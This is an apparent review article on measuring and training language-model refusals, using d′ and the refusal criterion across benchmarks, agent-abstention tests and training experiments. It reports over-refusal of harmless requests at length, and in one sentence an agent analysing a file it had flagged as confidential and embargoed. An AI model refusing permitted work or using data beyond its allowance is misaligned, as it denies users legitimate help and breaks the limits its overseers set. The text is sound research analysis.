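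Discriminability (d′) is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence of harm in harmless requests and the average in harmful ones. A model that refuses both kinds equally often has a d′ of 0. The criterion (c) is the position of the refusal threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means that the model refuses readily, and a positive c means that it is reluctant to refuse.

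### Three imaginary models

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 | 0.75 |
| B | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | +0.40 | 0.75 |
| C | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 | 0.90 |

For Model A, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(20%) is −0.842, so d′ = 1.645 + 0.842 ≈ 2.49 and c = −½(1.645 − 0.842) ≈ −0.40.

Models A and B are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and differ only in how readily they refuse. A developer could turn A into B by raising the threshold for refusing, but changing the threshold wouldn't turn either into C, which is better at telling the requests apart. The choice between A and B depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common harmful requests are. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, A answers 5 harmful requests and refuses 1,980 harmless ones, while B answers 20 and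 refuses 495.

Youden's J, in the last column, is *H* − *FA*. It runs from 0 for a model that refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often to 1 for one that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones. It doesn't assume a bell curve, but it changes when the threshold moves. A model with the same d′ as A and B but a c of +1.5 would refuse about 40% of harmful requests and almost no harmless ones, so its J would be only 0.40.

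A model that discriminates better can still be less accurate if its threshold is badly placed. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent the same request in a new conversation. Llama-3.1-405B was better than GPT-5.2 at telling the requests it would refuse from those it would answer (d′ of 3.29 against 2.40). But it predicted refusal far too readily (c of −0.86), so only 80.0% of its predictions were right, compared with 88.9% for GPT-5.2.

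The same formulas help to explain what changed between successive models in OR-Bench. This table converts the refusal rates that Cui and colleagues published for toxic prompts and hard harmless ones:

| Earlier and later model | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 to January 2024 | 1.4 → 1.4 | −0.9 → +0.4 |
| Llama-2-70B to Llama-3.1-70B | 1.0 → 2.4 | −2.2 → +0.7 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro to 1.5 Pro | 2.1 → 1.3 | +0.3 → −1.8 |
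| Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 → 2.0 | −2.2 → −0.9 |

OpenAI made GPT-3.5 Turbo much less ready to refuse, but the model became no better or worse at telling toxic prompts from harmless ones. Llama 3.1 refused far fewer toxic prompts than Llama 2, which makes it look less safe, but it was much better at telling the two apart. All these d′ values are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, because Cui and colleagues chose harmless prompts that are hard to distinguish from toxic ones.

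### What a system prompt changes

Gupta and Tanwisuth used d′ and c to find out whether a system prompt makes a model more discerning or only more cautious. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. The prompts also varied in detail, from a vague instruction to an explicit rule with a default for uncertain cases. Ten open models each received 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under every prompt, while three commercial models received far fewer.

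The researchers measured each factor's influence with partial η² (eta squared), the share of the variation that the factor explains after the other factors' effects are set aside. The values in a column therefore don't add up to 1.

| Factor | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Family of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Level of detail | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

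Models differed greatly in how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones and in how readily they refused. System prompts mostly changed how readily they refused. The average c, which is lower when models are readier to refuse, fell from 0.553 under prompts that put answering first to 0.302 under prompts that put refusal first, and it fell for all 13 models. More detailed prompts also made models readier to refuse.

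These shifts are modest. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, about the average in this study, moving from the "answer" prompts to the "refuse" prompts would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. Among the ten open models, d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. With the threshold at the midpoint, a model with a d′ of 1 would refuse 69% of harmful requests and 31% of harmless ones, while a model with a d′ of 3 would refuse 93% and 7%. Choosing a different model can therefore change refusal rates much more than rewriting the system prompt.

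There are too few results to rank the three commercial models. The d′ was 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5, but each answered only 28 to 30 requests. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were harmful, so a different answer to one of them under one prompt changes the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points.

A small test also limits how high d′ can go. Because z(100%) is infinite, Gupta and Tanwisuth use a standard correction that replaces each rate with (refusals + ½) ÷ (requests + 1). A model that made no errors on 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests would then score about 3.6, and one that made no errors on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests would score about 6.0. They pooled responses across several prompts, which raises both limits but doesn't make them equal.

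Their main finding holds without the commercial models. Among the ten open models, the prompt family had a partial η² of 0.063 for d′ and 0.360 for c.

A more serious problem is that only refusals counted as hits, so a response that turned down a harmful request but offered a safe alternative counted as a failure to refuse. If Model C handled 30 of every 100 harmful requests this way and refused 65, its d′ would fall from 3.29 to about 2.0 and its c would rise to about +0.6, although it gave no additional harmful help. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was also less reliable on such responses. In a check of 105 responses, it agreed with a human reviewer on 18 of 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 safe alternatives. Models that often offer safe alternatives may therefore tell harmful requests from harmless ones better than their scores suggest.

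### Agents that should stop

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as booking travel or moving files. It also has to decide when to decline a task, usually because of a flaw or an unexpected risk. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one change that gives the agent a reason to stop. In one pair, the change is that the tool for verifying a traveller fails, and the instructions forbid cancelling the booking without verification.

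Stopping or asking for clarification counts as a hit on the flawed task and as a false alarm on the sound one. A positive c therefore means that the agent leans towards acting, just as a positive c for refusals means that a model leans towards answering.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest scores, and they were almost equal. They handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs, but this measure alone doesn't show how much their errors differed. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the sound tasks and stopped on 65.4% of the flawed ones, while Claude acted correctly on 76.5% and stopped on 79.0%. Gemini had both a higher d′ (2.06 against 1.73) and a higher c (0.56 against 0.01).

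| Developer | Average c | Lowest and highest c | Average d′ | Lowest and highest d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (3 models) | 0.20 | 0.01, 0.29 | 1.61 | 1.46, 1.73 |
| OpenAI (6 models) | 0.25 | 0.04, 0.54 | 1.32 | 0.99, 1.78 |
| Various (6 open models) | 0.51 | 0.35, 0.76 | 1.32 | 1.27, 1.44 |
| Google (2 models) | 0.70 | 0.56, 0.85 | 1.77 | 1.49, 2.06 |

Liu and colleagues report that the criterion (c) clusters by developer and call this the clearest difference between providers. But the clusters are loose. The ranges for Anthropic and OpenAI overlap almost completely, and the open models come from five developers, including OpenAI. The values for individual models imply that the four groups account for about 55% of the variation in c and about 45% of the variation in discriminability (d′). Random groups of the same sizes would account for about 19% of either on average. Developers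 seem to differ in how readily their agents stop, but they differ almost as much in discriminability.

A developer can also change how readily a model refuses while barely changing how well it tells harmful from harmless. Between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, d′ rose only from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's training rewarded action, which would make the newer model more eager to act without worsening its judgment.

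They also added instructions about restraint to the system prompts of three models. The stronger version told the agent to check that a request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't.

| Model | c | d′ | Both tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.85 → +0.24 | 1.49 → 1.90 | 40.1% → 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.76 → +0.40 | 1.32 → 1.80 | 36.9% → 58.2% |
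| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.01 → −0.65 | 1.73 → 1.77 | 59.1% → 51.2% |

The instructions made all three models stop more readily. That helped Gemini and DeepSeek, which had acted too readily, and hurt Claude, whose threshold had been about right. The instructions also raised d′ for Gemini and DeepSeek, a larger effect than the small ones Gupta and Tanwisuth found. The researchers wrote this version of the instructions knowing exactly which kinds of flaw the test contained, so it gave the models information about what to look for. An operator who doesn't know what problems to expect would probably see less improvement.

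d′ measures how well an agent's behaviour separates the two kinds of task, so a low d′ does not necessarily mean that the agent failed to notice the problem. Some flaws appear only while the agent is working, and in 74% of the failures on those tasks, the warning had already appeared in a tool's output. GPT-5.4 wrote that a file was confidential and under embargo, then analysed it anyway.

### Larger models tell cases apart better

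In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether it would be wise to use a given tool in a given situation. For example, a humidifier helps in a dry room but makes a wet one worse. A model needs the same knowledge to judge either case, and only the state of the room changes the answer. They used a fixed rule to score how much each tool would help or harm, and measured a model's sensitivity, their counterpart to d′, by how steeply its share of "Yes" answers rose with that score. Their criterion is the score at which half the answers are "Yes", so a positive criterion means reluctance to act. Liu and colleagues use the opposite sign.

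Sensitivity rose with size within almost every model family. In Qwen3, it was 0.34 at 4 billion parameters, 0.44 at 8 billion and 0.58 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it rose from 0.34 at 9 billion to 0.44 at 27 billion. Qwen3.5 was the exception, with its highest sensitivity at 9 billion.

Across all the families together, the criterion was unrelated to model size. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so the first was biased against recommending tools and the second towards it. In most families with several sizes, the criterion moved towards zero as the models grew, but part of this change comes from the formula, which automatically shrinks the criterion as sensitivity rises.

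Some of the apparent reluctance was only a habit of answering "No". Dong and colleagues tested for this by reversing the question for 16 models, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly answered "No" to both versions, so they appeared reluctant in one and eager in the other. Most of the other models stayed reluctant in both.

Dong and colleagues also showed that training can move the criterion on its own. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it readier to act, then trained an unadjusted copy to imitate it. The criterion moved towards acting in all four models they trained this way, although the change fell just short of significance in one, and sensitivity didn't change significantly in any. When they trained on the correct answers instead, sensitivity rose, accuracy rose by 17 to 24 percentage points, and the criterion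 also moved. But the improvement in sensitivity didn't carry over to other tests.

### From using tools to refusing harmful requests

Neither of the studies on when to act used malicious requests. Stopping because instructions conflict is part of doing a job properly, while refusing to write propaganda means turning down a job the model could do well. A model could therefore be good at one of these decisions and poor at the other.

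A model's readiness to act is a weak guide to its readiness to refuse. Dong and colleagues compared each model's criterion on their test with its criterion on four other tests of when to act. They found no significant relationship on three, and the relationship on the fourth depended on three models. If a model's criterion on one tool-use test doesn't predict its criterion on another, there is little reason to expect it to predict how the model handles disinformation. Three of the models that Liu and colleagues tested also appear in Kanke's test of misleading replies. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most ready to act of the three and, as that would suggest, almost never refused Kanke's requests. But GPT-5.5 refused slightly more of those requests than Claude Opus 4.7, although it was much less ready to stop when acting as an agent.

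Sensitivity carries over better. It correlated with d′ on three of the four other tests, at 0.67 to 0.70, and the relationship held after the researchers allowed for model size. Six models also appear in both their study and the one by Gupta and Tanwisuth, which allows a small direct comparison with refusals:

| Model | Sensitivity, Dong and colleagues | d′ for refusals, Gupta and Tanwisuth |
|---|---|---|
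| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.65 | 2.29 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.50 | 3.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.48 | 1.18 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 0.28 | 2.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10 | 1.79 |

Four of these models rank in nearly the same order on both measures. The two DeepSeek models are exceptions, because they judged tools reasonably well but were the worst at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Both come from DeepSeek's further training of other companies' models, which may have weakened their refusals without damaging their general judgment. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since Gupta and Tanwisuth cut responses off at 512 tokens, and models that write out long reasoning may not have reached an answer by then. But Al Hasan and Biswas had also found that DeepSeek's version of Qwen produced much more harmful content than Alibaba's, so the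 cut-off probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Size seems to have the same effect on refusals, though the evidence is limited. In the data from Gupta and Tanwisuth, d′ increased from 1.79 for Llama-3.1-8B to 2.29 for Llama-3.3-70B, from 1.82 for Qwen-2-7B to 2.35 for Qwen-2.5-72B, and from 2.82 for the smaller Gemma 4 model to 3.02 for the larger one. The larger Llama and Qwen models are also newer versions, so only the Gemma pair isolates size, and the difference there is small. The developer matters at least as much as size, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored higher than both Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B.

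Better discrimination doesn't imply more refusals overall, because it means refusing more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones.

### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that the evidence of harm varies as much among harmful requests as among harmless ones. That may be wrong, since harmful requests range from blatant to heavily disguised. Suppose the evidence has a standard deviation of 1 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones, and the two averages are 2.5 apart. With a low threshold, a model might refuse 89% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones, for a d′ of 1.25. Raising the threshold by 2 would change the rates to 60% and 2.3% and increase d′ to 2.25, so the model would seem much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones even though only its threshold had changed.

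This could affect the OR-Bench comparison above. The three models there that refuse most readily (Llama-2-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) also have the three lowest values of d′. Changes in threshold may explain part of the improvement from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and part of the decline between the two Gemini models.

Dong and colleagues found a clear case of such an error. After they made Qwen3-8B readier to act, its d′ rose by 0.72 on a test of judging whether a problem contains enough information to solve. But the model had become slightly worse as measured by the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. This measure is how often a problem with enough information scored higher than one without, and they calculated it from the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer. The method needs those probabilities and a short, fixed set of answers, so it is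 hard to apply to free-form refusals from commercial chatbots.

The formulas also assume the harm labels are correct. Suppose 5% of the requests labelled harmful are really harmless, and 5% of those labelled harmless are really harmful. A perfect model would then appear to refuse 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, the same rates as Model C. On such a test, a d′ above 3.29 would mean the model had reproduced some of the labellers' mistakes.

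Prompts often have no clearly correct label. Claude 3 Opus judged many more OR-Bench prompts harmful than the moderator models did. A model that consistently follows a stricter policy than the labellers will get a low d′ even if it applies that policy perfectly. Such disagreement is likely over disinformation, because people differ on where one-sided persuasion becomes deception.

d′ also depends on how difficult the requests are, so values from different tests aren't comparable. In Gondil's experiment, GPT-5.2's d′ for predicting its own refusals was 1.78 on requests it almost always answered, but only 0.51 on those it refused 20% to 40% of the time. A benchmark full of borderline requests will make every model look worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than a benchmark of obvious cases will.

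The definition of a refusal can reverse the ranking of two models. When Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals, GPT-5.2 predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama-3.1-405B. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's stayed at about 80%. GPT-5.2 often declined one part of a request and helped with another, which Llama rarely did.

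## What training experiments and model internals show about the causes

Refusal rates and d′ measure how a model behaves, but not what causes that behavior. The causes are hard to isolate by comparing commercial models, because the models differ in size, data, rules and training all at once, and their developers keep the training data private. Researchers instead train copies of the same open model with one factor changed, or alter a model's internals and observe the effect. These experiments show that a few hundred training examples, or even just their opening words, can strongly affect how often a model refuses harmless requests.

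### The rules that developers publish

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models as the Model Spec, and Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Developers use such documents in training, often by having a model judge responses against them, so different rules should lead to different refusals.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI handle conflicts between reasonable principles. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs.

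The twelve models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of these requests, and many of the differences were between developers. Claude models more often prioritized ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models more often prioritized efficiency. On the requests that divided the models most, OpenAI's o3 gave more flat refusals than any other model, and Claude models usually explained why they declined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with less than 10% of these requests, but the researchers had selected them for disagreement, so it would comply far more often in ordinary use.

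All the OpenAI models refused one request that is close to disinformation, to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this broke OpenAI's own rules of April 2025, under which models should "present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". The rules included an example in which the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. But models were also supposed to be factually accurate, and whether vaccines do more harm than good is largely a factual question, so it is debatable whether the refusals broke the rules.

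Models with the same rules can also behave differently. The five OpenAI models disagreed strongly on about 26,000 requests. When one user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. Three judge models found that all five responses followed the rules. In other cases, any two judges gave the same verdict only 68% to 77% of the time. If capable models can't agree on what the rules require, a model trained on their verdicts gets inconsistent feedback, and chance or other parts of its training may determine what it refuses.

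### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually teach refusal in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model example requests with good responses, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust its parameters to make those responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If refusals of harmful requests score well, the model will also start to refuse similar requests it never saw in training.

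Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the version that OpenAI used for o3, called deliberative alignment:

1. OpenAI attaches its safety rules for the topic to a request, and a model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A judge model with access to the rules discards unsafe answers.
3. OpenAI trains the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers but removes the rules from the request, so the model has to learn to apply them from memory.
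4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for refusing when it should and complying when it should.

A model can also learn refusals from another model's outputs. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, point out that Vicuna learned from people's conversations with ChatGPT and so inherited some of ChatGPT's safeguards. But ChatGPT rarely refused to write false articles, so those conversations probably contained few such refusals for Vicuna to learn.

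### How many safety examples

In an early experiment on the amount of safety data, Bianchi and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, on 20,000 ordinary instructions, and trained other copies on the same instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe response written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal.

Without any safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness started to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. With 2,000, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest.

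The amount of safety data changed refusals a great deal but had almost no effect on ability, at least in the models tested. As the number of safety examples rose from zero to 2,000, accuracy went from 77.2% to 77.1% on a reading test, from 34.8% to 34.6% on a science test and from 79.7% to 79.3% on a test of physical common sense. The researchers got similar results with a larger LLaMA model and with Falcon-7B.

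The format of the training examples also affected refusal. Models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, were more likely to obey harmful instructions than models trained to refuse the same requests phrased as instructions. A request to write a false news article is an instruction, so safety training that consists mostly of questions may not teach a model to refuse it.

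Bianchi and colleagues also found that even the model with no safety training gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but wrote an argument for the same claim when told to. This fits the behaviour of the GPT-3 models, which wrote up even well-known hoaxes.

### The wording of the refusals

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four open models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only how the refusals were written. A typical refusal in a training set has a stock statement, such as an apology for being unable to help, followed by a reason. They varied which of these parts the safety examples included.

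| Content of the refusal examples | Harmless prompts answered, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful prompts answered, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless prompts answered, Mistral-7B | Harmful prompts answered, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39% | 2%, 2% | 49% | 1%, 0% |
| Statement only | 48% | 3%, 2% | 56% | 5%, 1% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2%, 6% | 75% | 4%, 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4%, 5% | 83% | 6%, 8% |

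Removing the stock statement nearly doubled the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama answered. Its compliance with harmful prompts rose by four percentage points on one test and did not rise on another. These rates imply that Llama became less ready to refuse and also better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, with d′ rising from about 1.8 to between 2.1 and 2.6, depending on the harmful test.

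A model trained only on reasons for refusing still refuses harmful requests, but does so by explaining that the act is illegal or dangerous. A program that detects refusals by searching for apologies would miss many of these responses.

Kim and Kim think a stock opening encourages the model to react to alarming words instead of the meaning of the request. Three further tests with Llama support this, though one of them only weakly:

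- They put a friendly phrase thanking the user for asking in front of every reason. The model then answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, compared with 71% without the phrase, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from repeating the same opening.
- They replaced the single stock refusal with 15 varied ones. The share answered rose from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% for reasons alone.
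- They added the refusal statement only to examples containing one chosen word, such as "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless prompts containing "shoot", down from 88%. The effect was less clear for some other words. For "money" the share fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the chosen word was a different one.

Average scores on six tests of general ability differed by less than two percentage points between versions of the same model. Scores on individual tests varied more. Without the stock statement, Llama scored six points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but Mistral scored four points higher, so these differences are probably due to chance variation between training runs.

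### Harmless examples close to the boundary

The experiment closest to disinformation concerns political persuasion. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 refusals of manipulative political requests. They wanted the model to refuse to write propaganda or targeted manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election.

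| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative political requests refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe responses on three general safety tests | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 2.0% | 74.0% |

The model was trained only on political requests, but it also stopped helping with other kinds of harm. The XSTest result suggests this happened because the model had become quick to refuse almost anything that sounded dangerous. The training would look very successful if measured only by the model's harmful responses.

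Adding about 5,000 harmless political requests to a similar training set largely fixed the problem for political topics. The researchers made these by rewriting manipulative requests into harmless ones on the same subject. On 1,539 new pairs of manipulative and harmless requests, refusals of the harmless ones fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the manipulative ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. d′, one of the previous section's measures, rose from about 1.8 to 2.9.

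A model that has seen many refusals about elections and few helpful answers can do well in training by avoiding the topic. This may explain why the models that refused requests for election disinformation in Williams and colleagues' study generally also refused some ordinary election questions.

The source of the helpful answers also mattered. When López-Ávila and colleagues added general harmless requests with answers written by another model, XSTest over-refusal was 15.2%. With Qwen's own answers, it was 5.2%, but unsafe responses rose modestly. They screened only Qwen's answers for refusals, which may account for some of the improvement.

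These results come mostly from one small model and one training setup, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to other models.

### Rewarding safe help

Training that rewards only the right choice between complying and refusing works poorly for requests with an unclear purpose. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a celebration or building a bomb. Yuan and colleagues show that o3 fully answered a technical question about fireworks but refused a request for the same information in more suspicious wording.

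OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, scores the response instead of the decision to refuse. During reinforcement learning, each response to a safety-related request gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

Suppose the rules allow only a general answer to a request. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, and so earn 0. A bare refusal would score 1 for safety but perhaps only 0.1 for helpfulness, and so earn 0.1. A general explanation that points to safe alternatives might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, and so earn 0.6. Under the older method, the bare refusal could have earned full marks. Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining, so the model still has an incentive to refuse well when it can't safely provide any of what the user wants.

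To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the first major OpenAI model to use safe-completion training. Outside reviewers rated pairs of responses to 2,000 requests related to illegal behaviour, without knowing which model had produced each response.

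| Comparison | Training | Responses rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe-completion | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair is the better evidence, because GPT-5 Thinking also differs from o3 in its data, design and ability. OpenAI had also changed its rules on wrongdoing, replacing a test of whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for it with a test of whether the response would make harm materially easier. For example, the model can now outline common methods of car theft, which it might once have refused to do.

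OpenAI also used a model to grade responses to about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. In the matched pair, safe-completion training made responses safer when the user's purpose was unclear, but had little effect on safety when the purpose was plainly harmless or malicious. It raised helpfulness most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. The human reviewers' preferences are more persuasive because they had no such scale to follow.

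The mistakes also became milder. On requests related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

OpenAI reported results for illegal behaviour, sexual content, hate and private information, but not for disinformation. Later outside tests on disinformation gave mixed results. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to remove the harm from a false claim instead of refusing, which is what safe-completion training should produce. But Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on GPT-5, often wrote false health content. The training evidently didn't guarantee a safe product, though Microsoft's own changes may have contributed to the false content.

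*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work on explanations and safer alternatives, and presents a method that keeps the refusal but makes the rest of the response more constructive. The 16 models that Li and colleagues tested softened refusals mainly by offering or providing a safer alternative.

### Recognising harm and producing it

Training could make a model refuse by removing its ability to write harmful text, or by adding a tendency to decline that leaves the ability in place. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the ability and the tendency to decline are largely separate. The researchers identified parameters that matter for producing harmful responses but not for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, these were about 40,000 to 80,000 of the eight billion parameters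 (0.0005% to 0.001%).

The altered models produced far less harmful content, even when the researchers prevented them from refusing. But they could still recognise a harmful request, explain what was wrong with it and refuse it. Damaging a model's ability to refuse, in turn, left its ability to produce harmful text intact. Someone who can alter a model can therefore weaken its refusals without making it much less capable.

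Different kinds of harmful output partly depended on the same parameters. Removing those that mattered for writing malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. This overlap may be related to how the effects of political training spread to other topics in the experiment by López-Ávila and colleagues, although Orgad and colleagues did not test disinformation or political persuasion.

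The separation was not perfect. The altered models became more cautious, refused more harmless requests for financial advice and followed instructions somewhat less well. Later training on harmful examples also restored most of the harmful output, which suggests that the knowledge had remained in the models.

Safety training seems to create much of this separation, which was clearer in the same models after post-training than before it. In OLMo 3, whose developers released copies from each stage of training, separation that didn't depend on refusal appeared once training began to reward preferred responses over worse ones. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training in general could be responsible, rather than its safety content. But Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had plenty of training in following instructions but no explicit safety training, showed no such separation when they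 disabled its refusals.

If recognising harm and refusing are separate, a model can identify an article as false and harmful and still write it. Greater ability should then make refusals more accurate only if training has taught the model to base them on whether it recognises harm.

### When written reasoning decides

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether that reasoning affects refusals or merely accompanies a decision already made. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. Each model wrote five pieces of reasoning per request, then five answers from each.

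Answers based on the same piece of reasoning varied much less than answers based on different pieces. They would have varied equally if the decision came before the reasoning. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the outcome was almost fixed once the reasoning was written. Many requests always led to a refusal, but for others the same model could refuse or comply depending on which reasoning it produced.

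GPT-OSS-20B, which had deliberative-alignment training, settled gradually on whether to refuse these changeable requests. In a small Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model, the model's first sentence often determined the outcome. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite outcomes. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained in the same way, so both models probably learned the pattern from R1.

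How often a model refuses borderline requests depends partly on how it tends to reason, which it may have learned from another company's model. Even careless reasoning can determine whether the model refuses, since a single sentence sometimes decided the outcome before the model had analyzed the request.

### Turning refusal up with an adapter

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) changed a model's refusals without giving it any examples of refusing harmful requests. They used an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes how a model behaves while leaving its original parameters alone. The adapter had about 426,000 parameters, compared with about four billion in the model, Qwen3.5-4B.

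The researchers had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution. Some were conversations in which an AI advises on a difficult situation, and others were stories about an AI that follows the constitution's principles. For comparison, Claude wrote a second set based on a handbook about careful work that contained no ethical values. The researchers trained one adapter on each set and subtracted the second adapter from the first, which should leave mainly the effect of the values. They did the same with steering, which adds a learned signal to the model's internal activity as it writes.

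Both methods made the model much harder to manipulate into giving harmful help, especially over long conversations. They also raised over-refusal on XSTest and OR-Bench's hard prompts by 10 to 18 percentage points, about as much as simpler steering towards refusal did. General knowledge and mathematics scores hardly changed, but coding and tool use got somewhat worse. Effects in three other model families were smaller and more variable.

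The adapter trained on the careful-work handbook sharply reduced refusals and made the model easier to misuse. Extra training can therefore weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless.

Lowet and Kurzeja could also adjust the adapter's strength while the model was running. Turning it up blocked more misuse but also more harmless requests, much as a cautious system prompt mostly lowers a model's threshold for refusing. The adapter did make the model worse at coding and tool use, but that is no reason to think that a model refuses more because it is less capable.

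### From open models to commercial ones

These experiments establish that, in small open models, the number, wording and mix of training examples can each change refusals while the underlying model stays the same. OpenAI's matched pair shows a similar effect from the choice of reward in a commercial developer's system. How much each of these factors contributes to the differences between commercial products has to be inferred.

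Claude Opus 4 refused many more biology requests than Claude Sonnet 4, including a harmless one for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a classifier that Anthropic runs with Opus 4, which focuses on biological risks, and this inference is well supported.

Further training almost certainly made DeepSeek's version of Qwen-2.5-32B less safe than Alibaba's, but exactly how is unclear. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that DeepSeek documented no specific safety training for the smaller models it made in the same way. The lack of safety examples may be the cause, or the new training may have weakened earlier safeguards, as the careful-work adapter did.

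The reasons for Claude's reluctance to write propaganda are less clear. Lowet and Kurzeja showed that documents based on Claude's constitution can make a small Qwen model more cautious, so the constitution may well contribute. But the same behaviour could come from training data with many refusals of political requests, from a strict judge, or from a classifier. The consistency within model families doesn't show which of these is responsible, because a developer may reuse its rules, data and judges from one model to the next.

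## Whether more capable models refuse more

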